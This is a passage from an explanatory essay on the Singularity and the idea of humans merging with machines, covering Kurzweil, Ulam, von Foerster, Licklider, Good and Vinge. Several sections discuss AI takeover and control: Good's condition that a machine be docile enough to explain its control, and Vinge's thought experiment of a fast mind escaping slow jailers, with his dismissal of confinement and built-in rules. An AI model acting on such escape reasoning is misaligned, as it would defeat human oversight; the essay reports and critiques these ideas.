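# The Singularity as a merger of humans and machines: what futurists mean by it and what it assumes

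## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Futurists, writers who forecast technology decades ahead, use "the Singularity" to mean a future period of technological change too fast or too deep for present humans to follow. They disagree about what would cause it. In the best-known version, humans merge with their machines. The American inventor and computer scientist Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that there will be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine".

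Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines by taking machine intelligence into their own thinking until brain and machine work as one mind. He imagined billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, passing signals between neurons and computers. The machine part of a person's thinking would keep growing while the biological part stayed the same size, so most of the thinking would eventually happen outside the neurons. There would then be no good answer to the question of whether such a person is a human or a machine.

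Kurzweil also wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", since they would derive from human design and carry human civilisation on. He thinks our species is human because it seeks to extend its reach past its limits, and he sees no reason why a being made of circuits could not do the same. So "no distinction" is partly a forecast about brains and devices and partly a proposal about how to use the word "human". Somebody could accept every engineering prediction in the book and still reject the proposal. The "no distinction" claim also covers fewer people than it seems to, because Kurzweil allowed that some would wish to stay unenhanced, and a wholly biological person is still easy to tell from a machine.

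### Five claims and a date

Kurzweil's sentence, together with the hopes he attaches to it, bundles five claims:

1. Technology is accelerating: major advances follow one another at ever shorter intervals.
2. Intelligence far above the human level will come into existence.
3. Humans will join with that intelligence, as opposed to using it or living beside it.
4. Those who join will survive as themselves.
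5. All this will be good.

These ideas are easy to conflate. In the magazine *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) described the Singularity as a period of very fast and far-reaching technological change, and in the next sentence predicted that we will combine our brain power with our computers. The second statement does not follow from the first. Technology could accelerate for another century and give us cheaper chips and gene sequencing without producing any mind more intelligent than ours.

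Superhuman intelligence could also arise without a merger. The British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Kurzweil quotes in the 2005 chapter, imagined machines that design better machines until human intelligence is "left far behind". In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which identified two main components in the book's argument. The first, that progress in microelectronics and software will produce computers that equal and then far outstrip human reasoning, does not require humans to merge with machines.

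Whether a person would survive the merger is also a separate question. Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010) recounts a 2009 conference in New York where the philosopher David Chalmers considered a mind that moves into a computer. He asked first whether the resulting system would be conscious at all, and then whether it would be him. Of a conscious successor who was somebody else, he said, "Good for them, not so good for me." Both questions make sense even if nobody ever builds the machinery, because they are about what would happen to a person who merged with it.

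Kurzweil is more guarded about whether the change would be good than his reputation suggests. In 2005 he called the Singularity neither utopian nor dystopian, and warned that it would also amplify our ability to act on destructive inclinations. In the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he writes that life will improve profoundly if we meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but that if we fail, "our very survival is in question."

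The bundle is therefore less likely than any of its parts. If a reader gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). These numbers are only illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who has some doubt about each claim. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Records of past progress are direct evidence about acceleration, but they provide little evidence about whether a merged person is still you, which philosophers approach through thought experiments, and none about what makes a life good.

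Kurzweil also predicts that the Singularity will arrive around 2045, basing the date on long-term trends in technology. The other five claims could all be true even if the merger came in 2035 or 2100. Computing could also improve exactly on his schedule without anyone having merged with a machine by 2045.

### Terms for minds beyond the human

Superintelligence means an intelligence far beyond the best humans in practically every intellectual task. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition does not restrict what the mind is made of, so either a merged human or a machine with no human part could in principle be superintelligent.

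Enhancement means raising a person's abilities above the normal human range, as opposed to curing an illness. An implant that gives a deaf person ordinary hearing is a treatment, but the same kind of implant would be an enhancement if it let someone with good hearing pick up ultrasound.

The distinction matters for brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial*, a report by the Argentine news channel C5N, describes how people with paralysis used such a system in 2026 to control a digital avatar with speech and gestures at the same time. Present devices help patients regain lost functions, as C5N notes, but do not make healthy people more intelligent, which the merger would require.

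Uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer by copying or replacing what the brain does. It goes further than merging through an interface because the person ends up without a biological brain instead of keeping it and adding to it. The Playboy article describes a gradual form in which surgeons insert electrodes and the person's faculties pass one after another to outside hardware. Cameras take over vision, a net of microprocessors stores memories, and so on until the transfer is complete and the biological brain is discarded as medical waste.

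A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made from one, that has changed too much to count clearly as human. Whether a merged person would be a posthuman depends on how broadly a writer defines "human". Kurzweil defines it very broadly, so he can predict that most of our civilisation's intelligence will be nonbiological and insist in the same passage that the civilisation will remain human.

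### What a singularity is in mathematics

Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics and uses it as a metaphor. His mathematical example is the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, y grows from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and a small enough positive x makes y larger than any given number. The function has no value at x = 0, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. Mathematicians say that 1/x has a singularity at zero.

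The term also covers milder cases, which need not involve an infinity. Darling's online encyclopedia entry *singularity* gives the general meaning as a point where a curve or function behaves unusually, such as a cusp, where a curve comes to a sharp tip. Such points are common in the equations of physics. PBS's *are singularities real* points out that even the mathematics of a billiard ball bouncing off a hard wall can contain one. The singularity arises because physicists simplify the problem by assuming the wall is perfectly rigid, while real walls give a little.

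If x is time, the idea is about growth. Casual writing about the Singularity often confuses the two kinds of growth that matter here.

In exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water, leaves for a few weeks, and returns to find the whole lake covered. Seven doublings are enough, because they multiply the number of pads by 128. The result is startling, but the number of pads would be finite on every day, even if the lake had no shore and they kept spreading.

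Unlike exponential growth, hyperbolic growth increases without limit within a finite time. Take x = 1/(10 − t), with t in years. The quantity starts at 0.1. It doubles to 0.2 after 5 years, then to 0.4 after another 2.5 years, then to 0.8 after another 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the infinite series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At t = 10 the formula gives 1/0, which is undefined. The table compares this curve with an exponential one that has the same starting value and the same first doubling.

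| Years from start | Exponential, doubling every 5 years | Hyperbolic, 1/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 8.75 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 9.375 | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.40 | no value |

The difference comes from the feedback between size and growth. A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. In the hyperbolic example, the rate of increase is proportional to the square of the size, so the interest rate climbs as the sum grows, from 10 percent a year at the start to 20 percent after five years and 100 percent after nine. The two curves are hard to tell apart for the first few years, so it is risky to judge from a short stretch of data which kind of growth is under way.

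Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil describes exponential growth and, for information technology, "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Both are finite at every date. In his 2005 book he wrote that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and in his 2024 book that exponential growth "does not imply infinity". His Singularity is the period when the curve, though still finite, is so steep that it would look vertical to people living now.

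A hyperbolic curve has a date built into it. For example, x = 1/(10 − t) grows without limit as t approaches year 10. No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice the formula must stop being true by then. Kurzweil's forecast uses an exponential curve, which does not single out any date. To get a year from such a curve, a forecaster has to choose a level and work out when the curve will cross it. Kurzweil forecasts that by 2045 we will have extended our minds many millions of times over, and he uses the word "Singularity" because of that magnitude.

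### What a singularity is in physics

In Einstein's general relativity, matter and energy curve space and time, and we experience the curvature as gravity. If enough matter collapses into a small enough region, the equations give a singularity, where the curvature grows without limit. Quanta Magazine's *Singularities in Space-Time Prove Hard to Kill* (2025) traces the first such solution to Karl Schwarzschild in 1916. His solution describes what physicists later named a black hole. The singularity lies inside a boundary called the event horizon, and an outside observer never sees it because nothing within that boundary, not even light, can escape.

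In 1965 the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose showed that singularities do not require a perfectly round star. He proved that if gravity always attracts and a surface traps light, the path of at least one trapped light ray must end at a point beyond which it cannot continue. Most physicists doubt that such points exist in nature and think they mark where general relativity fails. Einstein Online calls their occurrence a failure of the theory and a strong sign that it is incomplete. "The singularity means a lack of predictability," the physicist Hong Liu told Quanta Magazine.

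Time magazine correctly traced the word "singularity" to astrophysics, but press reports often give it the wrong origin. Darren Orf (2025) wrote in *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years*, an article for *Popular Mechanics*, that futurists borrowed the concept from "the world of quantum physics". Early in 2026, Sputnik Türkiye's *Fütürist Kurzweil'den 'insanlık tekilliğe 19 yıl içinde ulaşacak' iddiası* (2026) repeated the claim in Turkish and Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026) repeated it in Hungarian. The concept comes from general relativity, which is a classical theory, meaning that it gives space-time one definite shape at every moment and ignores quantum effects.

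Physicists have mostly looked to quantum theory to remove singularities. It has done so once before, according to the Institute for Advanced Study. In an early model of the atom, electrons should have lost energy and crashed into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending at zero distance and infinite attraction. Nobody believed that atoms did this, and quantum theory replaced the model with one that has no singularity. Many physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to do the same for black holes, but the question is open. Quanta Magazine reports theorems by Aron Wall in 2010 and Raphael Bousso in 2025 in which singularities persist under at least mild quantum effects. The press error may come from Kurzweil's 2024 introduction, which mentions quantum mechanics alongside the black hole, but only as a reason to doubt that anything there is truly infinite.

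Kurzweil compares the Singularity to two parts of a black hole. In 2024 he compares it to the infinitely dense centre, where the known laws of physics break down. In 2005 he relies more on the event horizon, writing that we cannot look past it and "make complete sense of what lies beyond". This second comparison leads to the idea of a prediction horizon, the point beyond which present-day humans cannot foresee or understand what happens.

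The comparison with a black hole is loose, because a law of nature prevents outsiders from seeing past a black hole's horizon, while PBS observes that the obstacle to seeing the future is the limited human mind. Kurzweil expects that limit to shift. He thinks that people who merge with machines will improve their own thinking quickly enough to adapt, and that the apparent rupture in history exists only from the viewpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same image in an interview quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026). He said that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for good, yet everything still seems the same to that person.

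## How the word was coined and defined, 1958 to 1993

### Ulam's tribute to von Neumann

The use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history goes back to a tribute to John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded much of game theory and worked on the first electronic computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these developments gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

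This sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, not a quotation from von Neumann. Ulam put von Neumann's own words in quotation marks in the sentence just before it, but used none here. He did not record when the conversation took place, who else was there, or which speaker came up with "singularity". The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include a draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 and described as "written in haste". The draft already contains the sentence in its final form. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

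Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it does not settle towards any value or even towards infinity, as 1/x does near zero. Ulam did not say whether he meant the term this strictly. On the next page, though, he described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. This technique cannot extend a function to its own essential singularity. If Ulam had this in mind, the sentence means that history would stop being a guide to what comes next.

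Ulam's sentence is about accelerating change and does not mention machine minds. Elsewhere in the tribute, he discussed von Neumann's work on computing and automata without connecting it to the singularity. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann correctly guessed most of the events that led to the Second World War, but then thought it extremely likely that another calamity would follow almost at once, which did not happen.

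### A population curve that became infinite in 2026

Two years later, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, all at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. Their curve for the human population had a singularity on that date, when the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

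They started from a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a bottle compete for food and space, so growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The three authors therefore assumed that the growth rate per person rises with the number of people. They fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of past world population and got, in round figures:

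N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is close to 1, this is nearly the same hyperbola as 1/(10 − t). The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. The authors called this point a singularity, in the mathematical sense.

At the start of 1987, the formula's end date was 39.87 years away. Raising 39.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 38.4, and dividing 179 billion by 38.4 gives a predicted population of 4.66 billion. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the population passed 5 billion in 1987. The formula was therefore about 7 percent too low, 27 years after its publication. The table repeats the calculation for the other milestones that the magazine lists.

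| Year | Formula (billions) | Milestone reached (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8 |

IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the population fell below the formula's prediction in about 1993. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that growth had peaked much earlier, in the early 1960s, just after the article came out. But the population was still above the curve in 1987, so for about three decades anyone who compared the two totals would have thought the formula was working.

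When the date passed, there were about 8.3 billion people. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, with annual growth of 0.83 percent, while the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month.

The economist and demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the forecast was wrong about where the growth had come from. The population had grown because sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease helped more children survive, not because people were having more of them. That source of growth runs out once nearly every child lives, and families then tend to have fewer children. The forecast was based on the wrong feedback, which could not be detected from its good fit to past data.

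It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant any of this. The historian Alan MacEachern asks in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, and notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. The calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming a day was showmanship. The Polish broadcaster RMF FM notes in RMF24's *Koniec świata w piątek 13 listopada 2026 roku?* that the day would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday.

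The curve still matters to the idea of a technological Singularity because of its feedback loop. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) reads the model as one in which people produce technology and technology supports more people. He argues that the slowdown in births cancelled the singularity by breaking that loop, but that AI might restore it by letting money buy researchers directly. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that many participants at a Vienna conference marking the predicted date laughed at the old forecast and then discussed superintelligent computers.

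### Licklider's partnership

In the same year as the doomsday article, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people and computers should think together. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The larva feeds in the tree's ovary, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider hoped that within a few years brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" and that the pair would think as no brain had before.

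In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to keep track of his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he wanted to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures to a common form, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He knew that his habits might not be typical, and said he hoped they were not, but he concluded that machines should do the searching, calculating and plotting while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

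Licklider's "coupling" did not involve surgery. The obstacles he listed were memory, programming languages, input and output equipment, and the cost of computer time. The partners in his scheme remain two different organisms, like the tree and the insect, so it falls short of the merger that Kurzweil later forecast. Licklider came close to that merger in one passage, where he expected the contributions of human and machine to blend so completely in many operations that they would be hard to separate.

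He did not expect the partnership to last. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in history. The division of labour was also provisional, since people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". Anyone who hopes that joining with machines will keep humans in charge has to explain why that period would not end.

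### Good's intelligence explosion

Other writers of the period expected machines to overtake people without any partnership. The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, whose phrase "left far behind" Kurzweil quotes, described how this might happen, an idea Muehlhauser traces in Good's work back to 1959.

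Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Raising it to the intelligence of a human baby would multiply the cost many times, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Isaac Newton, or better, would add only a small percentage more. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He wrote that science would then develop explosively.

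The famous version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
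4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, which would cause an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth, which Good said would "unquestionably" follow. That step also assumes that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine is 10 points better than its designers on some scale, the machine it designs adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Whether there is an explosion then depends on how large the early gains are. Good's definition does not determine that, because it depends on how hard it is to improve a mind.

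Good attached a condition to the last step, which people often leave out. The quotation page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make". The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the rest: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because it lets people build the machine without knowing how to control it, as long as the machine is already cooperative enough to teach them. If it was not, Good's argument would give them no second chance, because the machine would by definition be better than they are at every intellectual task, including working out how to control a machine.

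Good was nevertheless hopeful. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them. This amounts to a prediction horizon, though he did not use the word "singularity" or suggest that people would merge with machines.

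### Moravec's heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described being overtaken by machines in friendlier terms. He forecast that intelligent machines would become humanity's heirs, descended from our minds instead of our bodies, and would carry our culture forward after outgrowing us. He thought we could see this as parents see their children's success. He allowed that people might join the machines, and told a story in which a person's mind moves from brain to computer, but his forecast did not depend on anyone doing so.

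Vinge based his timing on comparisons between computers and the brain. He describes a workshop in August 1992 at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where specialists agreed that machines could think but disagreed widely about how much hardware it would take. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest existing computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assumed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

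### Vinge makes superhuman intelligence the cause

Vernor Vinge (1944 to 2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 (SF Encyclopedia, *Vinge, Vernor*), connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him there that things would be very different soon after anyone built a machine as intelligent as a human. He explained that what followed would be in some sense unknowable, "since the creative impetus would not be from us".

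Vinge put the idea in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition, which he compared to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass far beyond our understanding.

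Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already run into the problem, because their job is to work out in detail what technology will do. In his view, an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world would still make sense to the reader. He returned to the point in 1993, writing that such writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". This explains why he defined the event by what people cannot foresee, but it is weak evidence about the future, since novelists could fail to imagine it for other reasons.

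Vinge used the idea of the wall in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), which he later republished in the collection *Across Realtime*. As Stewart Brand describes the story in *The Singularity* (1999), the characters spend a long stretch of history sealed outside time in devices called bobbles and come out to find everybody else gone. They learn from the last records that inventions which once took years were arriving in months and then in days, until the records stopped. They call what happened the Singularity, meaning a point where "extrapolation breaks down" and only models beyond human intelligence would work. The SF Encyclopedia observes that Vinge never has to describe the event, because the characters are suspended when it must have happened. Brand adds that in a 1985 afterword Vinge predicted a real Singularity within his readers' lifetimes.

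The word's meaning soon began to move away from Vinge's definition. In an April 1989 example from *Analog*, recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Marc Stiegler credited the idea to Vinge but described the Singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. That description is closer to Ulam's sentence than to the *Omni* piece because it leaves out greater intelligence.

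In his 1993 paper, Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb. A century of very fast ordinary invention might count as approaching the singularity under Ulam's wording, but not under Vinge's.

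### The 1993 paper and its four routes

Vinge presented the paper at a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract, in the copy titled *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He then listed four ways such intelligence might arise.

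| Route | What becomes superhumanly intelligent | Needs better computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Computers | Yes |
| Networks | A large computer network together with its users | Yes |
| Interfaces | People joined very closely to computers | Yes |
| Biology | People whose natural intellect has been improved | No |

Two of these routes, interfaces and biology, raise human intelligence. In the network route, people are at least part of what "wakes up". Only the interface route is a merger in Kurzweil's sense, and Vinge wrote that its users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", which leaves open whether the intelligence would really be theirs. Merger was therefore one way for the Singularity to happen, but not part of its definition. A superhuman computer would bring about Vinge's Singularity even if nobody ever connected a brain to it.

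The variety of routes gave Vinge confidence that one would succeed. The argument is weaker than it looks, because three of the four routes depend on progress in computer hardware, and a stall there would leave only the biological one. He also based his date on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising AI within thirty years for the past three decades, so Vinge committed himself to calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That window is still open, and it closes seven years after the thirty-year limit in his abstract.

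Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would change everything because it would solve problems so much faster. Natural selection tries out solutions on living animals over many generations. Humans can test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones, which makes them thousands of times faster at many problems. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. They could also build their own successors, in less time with each generation. This last step is the explosion Good described, and Vinge said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway.

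Vinge, though, rejected Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. He thought the difference in intelligence would be too great, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. He might be wrong because machines cannot think at all, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued, or because neurons are far more powerful than most people believed. In either case, he expected growth in hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Computers would be extremely powerful, but none would ever wake up. People would probably see this as a golden age, but it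 would also be the end of progress.

He expected different signs if he was right. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until technological unemployment finally arrived. Radical ideas would spread faster and become commonplace sooner. The event itself would probably surprise everyone, perhaps even the researchers who caused it while adjusting a few parameters. The two sets of signs overlap only partly, but neither would identify the Singularity by itself. For example, software far below human level in most respects could still put many people out of work.

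### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge claimed only that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage over competitors. Even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were terrified of it, each would know that its rivals stood to gain by going ahead, so a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

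The argument holds only if each step towards superhuman intelligence benefits whoever takes it, early enough to outweigh the danger, and rivals cannot make and enforce an agreement to stop. Vinge asserted both conditions and gave no historical case for either. Competition is a good reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but it does not show that restraint is impossible, especially if every competitor expects to lose control of the result and so has nothing to gain by coming first. Vinge himself wrote that we have some freedom to set the event's initial conditions, although, as with an avalanche that small things can trigger, it may not be clear which way to push.

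The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with limited access to outside data, and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. In a year, they would do as much thinking as you do in about 32 seconds. Vinge argued that over a period of years, as you experienced time, you would surely find a way out.

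Vinge called a mind that thinks as a human does, only faster, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind run at enormous speed would reach a human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog, and he clearly thought it would not. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak form, and that anyone who wanted to guess at the world after the Singularity should think about the strong one.

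Vinge therefore understates his case with the jail example, since he uses only the weak form. But he also assumes that a fast mind has some exit to find. A prisoner with a million years to think cannot walk through a wall, and how much a mind can do with limited data is a separate question from how fast it thinks. Vinge would presumably reply that someone has to read the machine's answers for it to be useful, so there is always a channel to the outside.

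Besides Drexler's proposal, Vinge also dismissed the idea of building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. This objection depends on the same premise as his argument about bans. It would fail if a machine with such rules turned out to be more useful than an unrestricted one, for example because its owners could trust it with more.

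An implant that only sped up a person's thinking would produce weak superhumanity, and the mind would still be recognisably human. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far more richly than speech allows, so that pieces of a self could be copied and combined. If merging with machines leads to minds like these, the person who merged may be hard to distinguish afterwards.

### Intelligence amplification as the safer hope

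Vinge observed that when people talked about creating superhuman intelligence, they usually imagined an AI project. He wanted to draw attention to a contrasting approach, raising human ability through networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification. He said this was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing, because every improvement in people's access to information adds to natural intelligence. He guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test of the time.

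Vinge thought this was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human, so engineers could build on a working system before they fully understood it. He cited two precedents from biology. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms drives a good deal of evolution, and the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an accessory to something more primitive, based on growing crystals. Vinge called the second precedent conjectural. It is also slightly uncomfortable for humans, because the life that grew out of the crystals left them behind.

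Some of Vinge's projects were close to what Licklider had wanted, though his reference list includes Good and not Licklider. He proposed software that would combine human intuition with computer power on problems normally left to machines, joint work between artists and computers, and human-computer teams in chess tournaments. He wanted decision software to take guidance from its users as well as give them answers. He thought groups working over a local network might come to function as a "combination organism", with rules of order to keep everyone's attention on the task. Of these projects, he thought the Internet was moving fastest, and he believed people vastly underestimated its power.

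Vinge also described projects that would put devices inside the body. He noted that engineers could already make devices to connect nerves with silicon, which would be useful for artificial limbs, and he saw this as a step towards direct communication with the brain. Adding a rich new connection to an adult brain that had developed without one would be the hard part, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, where the connection would be present as the brain formed. He did not expect success in the first years.

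Vinge had hoped that all this would turn up some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity. He reasoned that if superhuman intelligence grew out of people, they would take part in what came next, and whatever took over would remember being human. In the best future he could imagine, humans would become their own successors. Knowing where they came from would temper any injustice, and they would treat kindly those who chose to stay as they were.

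Vinge ended up much less sure. He wrote that he could say with confidence only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give us more options. Some of them struck him as frightening on their face. Amplifying individuals would create an elite, and millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly. A creature designed from scratch would not have to inherit that tendency, and Vinge thought it might be far more benign than one with human instincts.

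## Kurzweil makes merger the definition and sets the date, 1999 to 2024

Vinge treated merging people with computers as one of four routes to the Singularity. Kurzweil eventually defined the Singularity as this merger, though for some years he used the word in more than one way.

### From distant result to definition

Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with the prediction that machines would match human intelligence sometime between 2020 and 2050. In a talk published by the website Edge in March 2001, he said he had later begun to ask what life would be like after that. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was his first long answer. In it he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with humans and try to tell which is which. He has kept that date ever since.

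*Merging Human and Machine* (Kurzweil, 2000) sets out a timeline in five stages. In the third stage, $1,000 of computing equals about a thousand human brains, and implants begin to improve people's memory and reasoning. The merger comes only in the fifth stage, when there is "no longer any clear distinction between humans and computers" and minds that run as software on the web far outnumber people who still think with neurons. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* puts that last stage at 2099, seventy years after a machine passes the Turing test. Six years after that book, Kurzweil expected the distinction to disappear much earlier, around 2045.

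Kurzweil used two definitions in 2001. In his January essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he described the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history, with the merger as its "most significant implication". Two months later, in the Edge talk, he called the Singularity itself a merger of human and machine intelligence, then added that the word had many definitions.

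Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, described an "intimate merger" between our species and its technology, but called it "just the precursor" to the Singularity. The Singularity would begin when machines that redesign themselves made progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. By 2024 he had dropped this distinction. He wrote that we will merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave us, and that "This event is what I mean by the Singularity."

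The change means that better AI alone can no longer confirm the forecast. Suppose that in 2045 machines make a century's worth of discoveries every week, but nobody has connected a brain to one. The Singularity would have arrived by the standard of the 2005 interview, because progress would be too fast for people to follow, but not by the 2024 definition, which requires a merger.

### The law of accelerating returns

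Kurzweil began to study trends because he was an inventor. As he told Edge, most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their product, not because they cannot make it work. He wanted to know what computers would be able to do by the time he finished building something. From these studies he drew the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. In the 2001 essay he argued for it in these steps:

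1. An evolutionary process uses what it has produced so far to produce the next stage. Engineers, for example, design new computers with the help of existing ones.
2. Better tools bring the next improvement sooner, so progress speeds up.
3. Any single method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually runs out. Its progress follows an S-shaped curve that is slow at first, then fast, then flat.
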